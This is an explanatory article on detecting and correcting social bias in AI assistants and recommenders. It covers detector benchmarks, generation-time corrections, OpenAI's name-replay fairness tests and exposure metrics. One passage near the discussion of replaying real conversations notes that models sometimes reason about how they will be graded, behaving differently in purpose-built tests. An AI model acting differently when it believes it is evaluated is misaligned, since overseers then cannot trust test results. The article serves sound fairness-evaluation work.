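The detector that takes the least computation is a list of words that trigger a flag. It adds almost no delay, but it can't distinguish a stereotype from a complaint about one. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, give the example of a comment objecting that people "think every black person is a criminal". A word list also misses stereotypes expressed in ordinary language. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested detectors on the reasoning that models wrote before generating programs to rank job applicants, students or patients. A word list reached an F1 of 69%, compared with 83% for the best fine-tuned classifier.

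A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model that developers train further on labelled texts, here marked "biased" or "unbiased". A guard model is similar, but its developers train it to flag harmful text more broadly, including threats and hate speech. A judge model needs no extra training, only instructions and perhaps a few labelled examples.

Majumdar and colleagues compared all three. They combined 12 datasets into 46,781 English texts, about 70% of them biased, and used roughly half for training and half for testing. They removed test texts that closely resembled training texts. Each detector had to decide whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics, such as race, age or disability, it targeted. The table gives results for the first task. The guard model and the judge model received ten labelled examples with each text.

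| Detector | F1 | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts wrongly flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (fine-tuned) | 92.0% | 5.0% | 32.8% | 13 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL (fine-tuned) | 93.8% | 4.7% | 22.5% | 102 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 75.2% | 35.9% | 18.6% | 371 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B (judge model) | 88.8% | 4.6% | 55.7% | 591 ms |

When 70% of texts are biased, flagging every one of them gives an F1 of about 82%. The guard model scores lower than that, and the judge model's 88.8% is only modestly higher. Four general-purpose models given no labelled examples scored between 82% and 84%, about the same as flagging everything. The judge model's main weakness is false alarms, which can increase when its instructions name the groups being compared.

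The fine-tuned classifiers were faster and more accurate than the judge model. They also need less computing power, with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with the judge model's 70 billion. Their main drawback is that they need labelled data.

The detectors differed widely on items from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Each question is about two people from different groups, and the possible answers are either person or "unknown". Suppose a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both apply for a job, and the question is who struggled with the software. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown" and choosing the older applicant relies on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds the facts needed to answer. To test detectors, Majumdar and colleagues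 joined the disambiguated texts to their answers. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 16.8% on these items, the judge model 73.7%, and DeBERTa 94.7%.

Llama Guard 3 scored low on BBQ, whose items contain stereotypes but few hostile words. It did far better on a set of hateful posts, scoring 90.1% against DeBERTa's 91.2%. An operator who relies on a guard model to catch bias may therefore catch mostly hate speech. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and newer guard models may handle stereotypes better.

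DeBERTa's high score overstates its ability, because its training data included other BBQ items. Even after near-duplicates are removed, BBQ items share a format, so a classifier can learn what a biased BBQ item looks like without learning to recognise the same stereotype in a chat. DeBERTa also scored 100% on a dataset of sentences about gender and occupations, probably more because those sentences are predictable than because it grasps bias. Before choosing a detector, an operator should label a few hundred of its own assistant's responses and test the candidates on them.

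Detectors can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. DeBERTa missed bias 21 percentage points more often for the worst-detected of the nine characteristics than for the best-detected. Across detectors, accuracy tended to be lowest for bias about nationality and physical appearance. Detectors had particular trouble with texts that target two characteristics at once. DeBERTa's miss rate for texts aimed at both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 28 points from its rate for texts aimed at only one. A monthly count of flags by targeted group would therefore understate bias against the groups for which the detector often misses it.

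### Why most flags are wrong

Most items in these benchmarks are biased, whereas very few responses in ordinary traffic are likely to be. Suppose an assistant gives a million responses, of which 0.1% are biased, and a detector catches 90% of the biased ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
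| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags, under 2%, are correct. If a reviewer spent one minute on each flag, finding those 900 responses would take about 850 hours. Automatic blocking would be worse, because it would remove 55 good answers for every biased one.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic. Every detector in the benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues wrongly flagged at least 18% of unbiased texts, and at DeBERTa's rates only 0.4% of flags would be right. The false-alarm rate should be lower on real traffic, since many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention a group, while people often ask assistants about things like spreadsheets and recipes. But it would have to fall to about one unbiased response in 1,100 for half the flags in this example to be right.

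Scoring by sentence adds to the problem, since each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The test results in *LLM BiasScope* imply that its detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the unbiased news sentences. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, an unbiased response of twenty sentences would have an 82% chance of containing at least one flag. Raising the threshold or requiring several flagged sentences would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more responses that contain only one biased sentence.

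Using two detectors in sequence also increases the share of flags that are correct. If a second detector with the same error rates checked only the flagged responses and made independent mistakes, 810 biased and about 2,500 unbiased responses would remain flagged, so roughly a quarter of the flags would be correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

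The share of flagged responses is also a poor estimate of the share that are biased. In the example, the first is 5.085% and the second 0.1%. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true figure:

$$\frac{5.085\% - 5\%}{90\% - 5\%} = 0.1\%$$

But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4.9%, the same number of flags would imply that 0.22% of responses were biased, more than twice the original estimate. So flags might rise only because more people are asking about immigration after an election.

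False alarms can also create a disparity. Majumdar and colleagues warn that detectors may misclassify legitimate statements about identity and so silence marginalised groups. If a monitor blocks responses that discuss race or disability, users who ask about their own race or disability will lose more good answers than other users. A monitor that scores only content will not record this disparity.

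### Correcting an answer during generation

Software can also intervene while the model is working on its answer, most simply by giving it an instruction. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-14B to rely only on the text of each BBQ question and watch for possible bias. Its error rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.3% to 0.2%, but on disambiguated questions it rose from 11.1% to 29.2%. The rise came mostly from answering "unknown" when the text contained the answer, which would make an assistant less useful even though it looked less biased.

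#### Filtering several attempts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ramineni and colleagues had small models answer each BBQ question eight times, used a judge model to discard attempts whose reasoning seemed likely to lead to a biased answer, and took the most common answer among the rest. The table gives the share of answers that were correct, then the share that were wrong and matched the stereotype.

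| Model | One attempt | Vote of all eight | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% / 3.6% | 90.0% / 2.6% | 90.7% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5% / 4.3% | 90.0% / 4.0% | 91.2% / 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.6% / 16.8% | 69.1% / 16.5% | 75.1% / 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.3% / 13.4% | 72.6% / 12.4% | 77.3% / 7.4% |

The middle column shows that voting improves accuracy even without a bias detector. Voting accounts for most of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement on both measures, but for the other three models, filtering accounts for most of the reduction in bias.

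In an analysis of about 125,000 reasoning traces checked by a judge model, the best predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, where the reasoning kept expressing doubt or returning to the same options. Unsupported assumptions about a group were a significant predictor on ambiguous questions but not overall. A monitor that searches the reasoning only for stereotypes would therefore miss many of the traces that lead to biased answers.

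This method takes a lot of computation, since every question requires eight attempts and eight judgments. The user also sees nothing until the vote. The method needs answers that software can count, and eight cover letters have no majority, so it doesn't transfer directly to most of what people ask an assistant to write.

#### Intervening when a score crosses a threshold

The method in Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, works within a single attempt. After each reasoning step $t$, a judge model rates how far the step relies on a stereotype, and the software converts the rating to a number $b_t$ between 0 and 1. It then updates a running score:

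$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + b_t - k)$$

When the score exceeds a threshold $h$, the software inserts a message prompting the model to reconsider. With $k = 0.4$ and $h = 0.6$, one step with the highest possible rating raises the score from 0 to 0.6, which doesn't exceed the threshold. A second such step raises it to 1.2 and triggers the message. Steps rated below 0.4 lower the score, so an isolated suspicious step usually doesn't trigger the message. The researchers set $k$ and $h$ by trying different values, which doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, whereas a sequential test (a statistical test that stays valid when someone checks it after every observation) does.

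They tried the method on GPT-4o mini with 252 BBQ questions of each kind:

| Correction | Correct, disambiguated | Correct, ambiguous | Stereotyped answers, ambiguous | Messages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 94.0% | 4.8% | 0 |
| At fixed intervals | 82.9% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 1.00 |
| Threshold, GPT-4o mini as its own judge | 90.1% | 95.2% | 4.0% | 0.33 |
| Threshold, independent judge | 89.7% | 93.7% | 5.2% | 0.16 |

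Kim and colleagues show convincingly that interrupting at fixed intervals does harm and that the threshold avoids most of it. Their evidence that the method reduces bias in this model is much weaker. Stereotyped answers fell from 12 to 10 on 252 questions (4.8% to 4.0%), but there were 13 with an independent judge. On disambiguated questions, the model did best with no correction.

For models whose internal probabilities are accessible, the researchers also tried a signal that requires no judge. It measures how much more likely the model is to give the stereotyped answer than "not enough information". Across six models, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by 1 to 10 percentage points. On disambiguated questions it fell for five of the six, by 2 to 16 points, because the stereotyped answer is sometimes correct. One question included the fact that a son had previously been caught drinking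 and driving. The model used this fact to answer correctly, but the signal reached its maximum, and the resulting message led the model to change its answer to "not enough information". In total, interventions based on this signal made 3,112 correct answers to disambiguated questions wrong and corrected 761 wrong ones. Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem.

Both versions require extra computation. The judge roughly doubled the number of model calls for one small model, from 5.1 to 10.1 per question. Each inserted message also counts toward the model's limit on reasoning steps. One reasoning model failed to finish 8.5% of the disambiguated questions on which the judge-free signal triggered a message, compared with 4.5% of the others. The study reports unfinished answers separately, so its accuracy figures exclude these cases, in which a user would have received no answer.

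#### Changing the model's internal activations

The method in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* adjusts activations, the numbers that a model's neurons pass from one layer to the next. Before deployment, judge models rate a large set of responses for bias, and the researchers trace high ratings to the neurons that contributed most. During a conversation, the software only scales down the output of those neurons, which adds about 1.3 milliseconds per turn to a baseline of 28 milliseconds.

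On BBQ, the method reduced Mistral 7B's share of biased responses from 34.8% to 19.6% for questions about age, and from 53.1% to 21.2% for questions about religion. For questions about race, however, another way of adjusting activations left 19.8% of responses biased, compared with 28.7% for this method. In conversations designed to trick the model into biased statements, the method raised the share of biased responses from 22.5% to 29.4%.

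The neurons evidently also serve useful functions, and the side effects of suppressing them depend on the method. When the researchers removed them permanently, the model scored 0.61 for retained knowledge, compared with 0.93 for the adjustable version, and its answers drifted off topic even on neutral questions. When they used a fixed mask that did not adapt to the conversation, the model refused more requests.

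Two problems make the results less certain. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main judge both when the researchers chose the neurons and when they evaluated the outcome, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge's preferences, although people checked a fifth of the sample. The published formula also appears to work backwards. It multiplies each selected neuron's output by

$$g = \sigma(1.0 \times S + 0.8 \times C)$$

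where $S$ is the current bias score, $C$ measures how far bias persists from earlier turns, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When both scores are 0, the neurons run at 50% of their normal output. When both are 1, they run at 86%, so suppression weakens as bias increases, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Anyone building on this work should check the released code first. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

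#### Rewriting the reasoning

An assistant's output can be biased without containing a biased sentence, as when it writes a program that gives male applicants extra points. A classifier for prose has little to assess in such a program, so Sun and colleagues' detector examines the reasoning that precedes it. The detector appends a sentence stating that the reasoning contains bias and measures how well the model, with a small trained add-on, predicts that sentence. If the model predicts it easily, the detector flags the reasoning. A larger model then rewrites the reasoning, and the original model generates the program from the new version.

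The detector reached an F1 of 88%. Rewriting reduced the share of biased programs from 56% to 9% on average across five models, while a code quality score went from 0.77 to 0.76. Instructions and examples in the prompt reduced the share to about 20%, but the quality score fell to between 0.55 and 0.69. Rewriting adds a call to a large model and a second round of generation, but only when the detector flags a problem.

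These results come from the benchmark on which the researchers developed the method. The researchers also applied it, without retraining, to 32 tasks from another benchmark, on new subjects such as housing and public benefits. There, the share of biased programs from Qwen2.5-Coder fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%, a drop that could be chance with 320 programs. On the original benchmark, it had fallen from 58% to 9%. The two benchmarks measure bias somewhat differently, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust any correction method tested on only one benchmark.

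The studies measured the gains from these correction methods only on benchmarks, not among people using a live assistant. BBQ tests how a model judges invented people, so fewer stereotyped answers there don't establish that women and men, or native and non-native speakers, get equally good help. The models tested were also small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may respond differently.

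### Showing users the score

An operator could show users a response's bias score and let them judge for themselves, instead of changing the response. This avoids blocking good answers. *LLM BiasScope* describes a tool that does this. It evaluates the tool's accuracy and speed but not whether the display changes anyone's judgment, and it warns that automated scores can seem more objective than they are.

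In the earlier example, users would see about 55 false warnings for every correct one, so they might start to ignore all warnings or distrust good answers about race or disability. Users might also assume that a response without a warning is fair, even though the detector can't determine whether someone else would have received a better response.

An operator can test how warnings affect users' judgment with a controlled experiment. It would randomly show warnings to some users and not to others, include both biased and unbiased responses, and measure how often each group accepts a biased claim or rejects a sound one. Counting clicks on the warning would not measure this effect, since a user can read a warning and still believe the stereotype.

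## Comparing an assistant's answers to different users

An operator can check whether another user would have received a better answer through counterfactual replay, which means resending a stored request to the assistant with only the user's apparent identity changed. Social scientists have long used the same idea. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with names like Emily or Greg had a 50% higher callback rate than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal. Eloundou and colleagues later applied the idea to ChatGPT by varying users' names.

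### How OpenAI replayed the chats

The study used 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers made between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. The researchers kept only the first message of each chat and used text without personal information. They discarded the few messages that revealed the writer's name, gender or race, because a request from "a mother of two" would not fit a user called Anthony.

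ChatGPT then answered each message as if it had the user's name on file. For gender, the researchers used 15 women's and 15 men's names from among the most common in US birth records since 1960. For race, they used 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. ChatGPT answered each message under two random names from each group, which gave four pairs of answers to compare.

A judge model, GPT-4o, read the request and one pair of answers, X and Y, without seeing the names. It then chose which would be a harmful stereotype: giving X to a woman and Y to a man, giving Y to a woman and X to a man, or neither.

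GPT-4o tended to favour the same option letter even after the answers were swapped. The software therefore ran every question twice, once in each order, and kept the lower of the two probabilities for each conclusion. Suppose that with X first, GPT-4o gives 60% to "X to a woman", 10% to "Y to a woman" and 30% to "neither", and that with Y first, it gives 15%, 55% and 30%. The lower values are 15%, 10% and 30%, which rescale to 27%, 18% and 55%, so a fairly confident finding of a stereotype becomes a weak one.

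### Why the judge must not know who got which answer

At first, the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received each answer. It labelled nearly every difference, however trivial, a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often labelled the same two answers harmful again, which is a contradiction. Rewording the instructions several times didn't solve the problem, but hiding the groups reduced it.

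A judge that can't see the groups has to guess which answer would stereotypically go to which group, and the software then compares that guess with the names actually used. An oversensitive judge therefore distorts the result much less. If the names had no effect on the answers, the judge might still label chance differences as stereotypes, but its guesses would match the real names as often as they contradicted them.

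ChatGPT sometimes addresses users by name, and when GPT-4o could see the name in an answer, it consistently rated that answer as a stereotype of the gender the name suggested. Eloundou and colleagues therefore replaced each name in the answers with a placeholder.

ChatGPT sometimes refuses a request under one name and answers it under another purely by chance, and GPT-4o often rated such pairs as harmful. If 1% of responses are refusals and 0.1% contain stereotypes, averaging out that noise takes a very large sample. The researchers therefore removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately.

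Anyone building a replay test should first run it with both answers generated under names from the same group. The measured rate should be close to zero. If it isn't, the judge or the software around it is faulty.

### The net harmful-stereotype rate

The study's main measure subtracts the pairs that reverse a stereotype from the pairs that match it:

$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{pair matches a harmful stereotype}) - P(\text{pair reverses it})$$

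When a user named Anthony asked for five simple "ECE" projects, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects in 95% of answers and early-childhood education projects in 5%. For a user named Ashley, the figures were 48% and 52%, which the table below rounds to half each.

| | Anthony gets engineering (95%) | Anthony gets education (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashley gets education (50%)** | 47.5%: matches the stereotype | 2.5%: same kind of answer |
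| **Ashley gets engineering (50%)** | 47.5%: same kind of answer | 2.5%: reverses the stereotype |

If the judge rates every mismatched pair as either matching or reversing a stereotype, the net rate is 47.5% − 2.5%, or 45 percentage points. If Anthony's answers were also evenly split, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, so the net rate would be zero.

The arithmetic is simpler than it looks. Let $p$ be the share of education answers under Ashley and $q$ the share under Anthony. Then

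$$p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q$$

When there are only two kinds of answer, the net rate is the difference between the groups' shares, which is the same quantity that demographic parity compares. Most requests don't have two clear categories of answer to count, so the method uses a judge.

Across the study's 66 tasks, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as matching ones in GPT-4o mini's answers. If names had no effect, the two rates would have been equal, so this is good evidence that names influenced the answers, even though both rates were very low.

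The net rate can miss bias. It averages over requests, so a stereotype on one request and its opposite on another would cancel out, although the researchers rarely saw the opposite kind. More importantly, it counts only differences that the judge labels as harmful stereotypes. If an assistant gave women vaguer answers about tax and the judge didn't label that as a harmful stereotype, the net rate would be zero.

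### What the study found in 2024

On random requests, the net gender rate was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks gave higher rates, with story writing the highest. Eloundou and colleagues report a rate above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on stories, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all traffic would have hidden this, so a monitor should report its results by task.

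Racial stereotypes generally received lower ratings than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

The researchers also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. Across 19 tasks, the models' gender rates were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage. Before it, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told one named Anthony that it concerned chromosomes. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. Two users who both get the right answer to a factual question can't get very different ones, so part of the reduction may come from models becoming more accurate, although this explanation works less well for stories.

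Rates of bias were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Outside researchers can reproduce custom instructions through OpenAI's programming interface, but at the time of the study they couldn't fully reproduce memory. An outside test that relies on custom instructions could therefore find only half the bias that users with stored memories encounter.

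#### Quality and style

Besides stereotyping users, an assistant can treat them unequally by giving some of them worse answers. GPT-4o also rated answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between women's and men's names and by at most 0.15% between racial groups, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

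The sample is large enough to make a sizeable gap in these ratings unlikely. But the answers could still differ in quality if GPT-4o doesn't recognise quality reliably, and the study's human raters checked its judgments of stereotypes and of two features of style, not these scores. The five-point scale is also coarse, so two answers could both earn a 5 for accuracy even if one left out a detail the user needed.

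A separate procedure looked for differences that nobody had specified in advance. GPT-4o read seven requests at a time, each with a pair of answers, and proposed short descriptions of any consistent difference, such as "uses simpler language". The software merged duplicates, had GPT-4o check each description against all the pairs, and kept only the descriptions that passed a significance test adjusted for their number. This partly addresses the criticism that monitoring detects only the differences its builders chose to measure.

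GPT-4o mini gave the simpler explanation to the user with a woman's name in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Users with men's names more often got technical terms. In career advice, answers to users with women's names had a friendlier tone (53.5%), while answers to users with men's names were more detailed and more often covered long-term planning (both 51.7%). These gaps are small, but they concern the help a user receives, which the stereotype rate mostly doesn't measure. They are also less reliable than the stereotype rate. GPT-4o agreed with human raters on which answer was simpler only 58% of the time, and the study presents this analysis as a proof of concept.

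#### Whether people agree with the judge

To test the stereotype ratings, the researchers had crowd workers rate about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison, with 40 workers rating each pair. All the requests came from public datasets, so no worker read a private chat. The figures below are from the conference version of the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the last column shows how often the judge and the average worker agreed on the direction of the stereotype.

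| Comparison | Correlation with people | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o is a good substitute for a panel of people on gender but a poor one on Hispanic names, so a low measured rate for those names is weak evidence that the true rate is low. The same-direction figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a rating close to zero can fall on either side by chance, but the correlation is also weak.

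The researchers' conclusion that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people holds for gender, but on Hispanic names Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. With only about 50 pairs, the difference could be partly luck, but it is still reason enough to choose a judge separately for each comparison.

### How OpenAI uses the test now

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company added the method to its standard evaluations to inform decisions about deploying future systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a revised version. The user now states the name in the chat ("Hi, I'm Ashley"), the assistant greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test covers only names associated with women and men. OpenAI chose the more than 600 requests because GPT-4o mini had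 shown high rates of bias on them. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. GPT-4o is still the judge.

In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI published these scores:

| Model | Score after dividing by ten | Implied rate on the hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.28% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% | 10.0% |
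| GPT-5.4 | 0.88% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% | 11.2% |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two. The scores show no clear progress from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

The published scores are also puzzling as estimates of normal use, because they are around ten times the rate of under 0.1% that the 2024 study measured on random requests. Newer models could be more biased, a name stated in the conversation could have more influence than a stored one, or ten could be far too small a divisor. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The divisor looks like the least reliable part of the estimate, since a single fixed number can't be right for every model.

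The test's requests are ones that GPT-4o mini handled badly, and a newer model may have different weaknesses. The test can show that a model repeats an old fault, which is useful before a release, but a good score is poor evidence that the model has no new ones. An operator who copies this design should regularly replace some of the requests and keep the others fixed so that results can be compared over time.

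### Why replay can't run on every message

The obvious obstacle is the number of model calls. The 2024 design needs four answers per message and eight calls to the judge, which compares four pairs of answers in two orders each. Even the smallest version needs one extra answer and two judge calls for each answer the user sees.

Because answers vary randomly, a single replay is not a sound basis for the software to block or change an answer. Even with a larger budget, the software would have to generate dozens of answers under each name to estimate the name's effect on that one request, while the user waited.

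Later turns are even harder to compare. If Ashley's first answer is about lesson plans, her next message will probably be about lesson plans too, and it would make no sense to replay it for Anthony, whose first answer was about circuits. The study therefore used only first messages, so it missed any difference that builds up over a conversation.

Finally, only about 15% of chats had a name to change. If names were the only signal of identity, a net rate of 0.1% on replayed requests would correspond to about 0.015% of all chats, or one in 6,700. Other details also signal identity, and features that remember more about users have probably raised the share of chats that contain some signal.

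### Replaying a sample beside live traffic

The practical way to run this comparison is to replay a small random sample of recent requests separately from the live service, so users don't have to wait. This gives a rate for the whole service but doesn't determine whether any one answer is biased. For a service with a million new chats a day, the 2024 design would need 4 million extra answers and 8 million judge calls to cover every chat. A daily sample of 5,000 chats would need 20,000 extra answers and 40,000 judge calls. Most operators could afford that, but they would have to combine samples over some time to detect a net rate as low as 0.1%.

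A purely random sample would contain few of the tasks where stereotypes are most common. The operator can include more story requests and career questions, report them separately, and then weight each task by its share of traffic to estimate the overall rate. It should also replay a fixed set of requests every day. If the rate rises in the random sample but not in the fixed set, people are probably asking for different things. If it rises in both, the assistant has probably changed.

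OpenAI already uses a similar method to forecast how often a new model will produce prohibited content. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed the final answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Software then labelled the new answers for prohibited content. The company forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually produced. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of content.

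The same pipeline could compare names by having the new model write the final answer twice, once for each name. This comparison would cover later turns, which the 2024 study could not. But the earlier answers in each conversation would stay the same and would still reflect any effect of the real user's identity. The comparison would therefore measure only the name's added effect on the last answer and would probably understate the total effect. Removing every clue to the user's identity is also much harder in a long conversation than in a single message.

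Replaying real conversations may also give a more representative picture than purpose-built tests. Models sometimes reason about how someone will grade them, which can make a test unrepresentative. OpenAI found very little of this reasoning when GPT-5.6 Sol continued real conversations, and significantly more in some of its purpose-built tests.

### What a change of name leaves out

Replay does not capture the effects of how people write and what they ask about. This is a serious gap because an assistant always receives the user's writing but only sometimes the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, who put a description of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the user was described as having less education or weaker English, which contrasts with the finding that names made no significant difference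 to quality.

Both results can be true because they concern different signals. A model can infer very little about schooling from a name like Ashley. Names can indicate social class in some places, as Abeliuk and colleagues showed with high- and low-status Chilean names, but the 30 names in OpenAI's gender test were too common to indicate it reliably.

An operator can extend replay by changing other details, the simplest being the user's stored profile. Eloundou and colleagues tried this on 12 tasks and a random sample of chats. They compared a user whose profile contained only "I live in Canada" with users whose profiles added one fact about themselves. The added fact identified the user as a woman, a non-binary person, a Hindu, a Jewish person, a Muslim, or a person with impaired hearing or sight.

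The woman's profile produced by far the most stereotyped answers, while the non-binary profile produced no significant bias. Ratings for the religious profiles were generally low except in stories. Ratings for the two disability profiles were low except in career advice, though the profile of a user with impaired sight also scored high on requests for creative prompts, which people often use to generate images. Stereotypes in career advice could deprive someone of an opportunity, and a test limited to gendered names would have missed this result for the disability profiles.

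It is less clear whether a stated gender has more effect than a name. The study's text describes the ratings for direct profiles as lower, but its chart's scales run to 0.7% for direct profiles and only 0.25% for names, which suggests the opposite. The two tests also compare women against different baselines, men in one and a user of unstated gender in the other.

Testing whether an assistant answers differently when users write in a dialect or weak English requires changing the message itself. A language model could rewrite each request in standard English and in a dialect, and the operator could compare the answers for accuracy and detail. Both versions must have the same meaning, because a vaguer request may reasonably get a vaguer answer. Speakers of the dialect should therefore check a sample of the rewrites. The rewriting model may also produce a caricature of the dialect, and the test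 would then measure how the assistant responds to the caricature.

No form of replay captures differences in what people ask. If one group asks more often about a disease that the assistant explains badly, its members get worse help even though the assistant would give anyone the same answer. Finding that disparity requires real traffic with group labels.

### Political bias in live traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real-world responses showed political bias, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. A language model scored responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's charged language, expressing political opinions of its own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. A separate test used about 500 prompts on roughly 100 topics,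 worded from five political perspectives. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias on it than GPT-4o and o3.

OpenAI's 0.01% figure for live traffic depends heavily on whether it is a share of all responses or only of political ones, since most people ask assistants about things other than politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The figure also depends on how many biased responses the scoring model misses, and a model strict enough to flag so few responses may well miss mild cases.

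The estimate measures the viewpoint of a response, which software can score without knowing who asked. This makes it feasible on live traffic, as with filters for offensive text, but it can't reveal a disparity between groups of users. An assistant could keep a political score of zero by giving everyone a balanced account of immigration policy, yet explain the policy less fully to people who write in imperfect English. An assistant that gave every user the same one-sided account would score badly, even though it treated them all alike. The prompts written from five perspectives come closer to comparing users, because they test whether a question's wording changes how even-handed the answer is. But they still compare ways of asking, and people in any group can hold any of the five views.

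## Measuring and re-ranking a recommender's results

A recommender ranks people or items, so software can compare groups arithmetically using their positions, whereas comparing two answers from an assistant takes a reader or a judge model. The operator still has to decide how much weight to give each position and what share each group should get.

### How much exposure a place gives

Users pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. Researchers usually represent this with a weight that falls with rank:

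$$w(\text{rank}) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + \text{rank})}$$

First place has an exposure weight of 1, second 0.63, third 0.50 and fourth 0.43, for a total of 2.56. If group A holds places 1 and 2 and group B holds places 3 and 4, each group has half the places, but A gets 1.63 of the 2.56, or about 64% of the exposure, and B gets 36%.

The formula is an assumption about attention, and the measured disparity depends heavily on that assumption. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this weight but note that if every place counts equally, an item's exposure is the number of lists it appears in. On that measure, A and B get 50% each. Some systems count only first place, which would give A 100%. An operator can replace the assumption with data by shuffling the results for a small share of users and recording how often they click the item in each place.

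### Why one list is not enough

No order of these four items gives the two groups equal exposure. The closest is A-B-B-A, which gives A 56%. But if half the users see A-B-B-A and the other half see B-A-A-B, each group gets exactly 50%. A monitor should therefore add up exposure over many lists and check whether the gap consistently favors one group, since a gap in a single list may mean nothing.

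Opposite gaps can cancel out in a total, as they can in the net stereotype rate, so the operator should also report exposure by type of search. A job candidate may be affected only by the list a particular recruiter sees.

Even over many lists, a single fairness score can mislead. Li and colleagues use a family of inequality indices with an adjustable setting. At one end of the setting's range, the index responds mostly to providers (the sellers or creators behind the items) who get very little exposure, and at the other end, to those who get a great deal. In tests on three datasets, changing the setting often reversed which of two recommendation methods looked fairer. The index also splits total inequality into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Suppose two groups of ten musicians each get half the exposure, but one musician in each group gets nearly all of it. The inequality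 between the groups is zero, even though eighteen of the twenty musicians get almost no exposure.

### Relevance, and fairness to both sides

Equal exposure is often the wrong target because some items suit the user better than others. A common alternative is exposure in proportion to relevance, meaning how useful the system expects each item to be. Suppose the two items from group A have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and the two from group B have 0.78 and 0.77. Group A then has 51% of the relevance but 64% of the exposure. Sorting by score turns a trivial difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure every time these items appear together. Varying the order from user to user would bring each group's share of exposure closer to its share of relevance.

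All this concerns fairness to the people or items in the list. Li and Hong (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, distinguish this provider-side fairness from consumer-side fairness, which means that different groups of users get equally good recommendations. A job site might show recruiters male and female candidates equally often but recommend less suitable vacancies to women.

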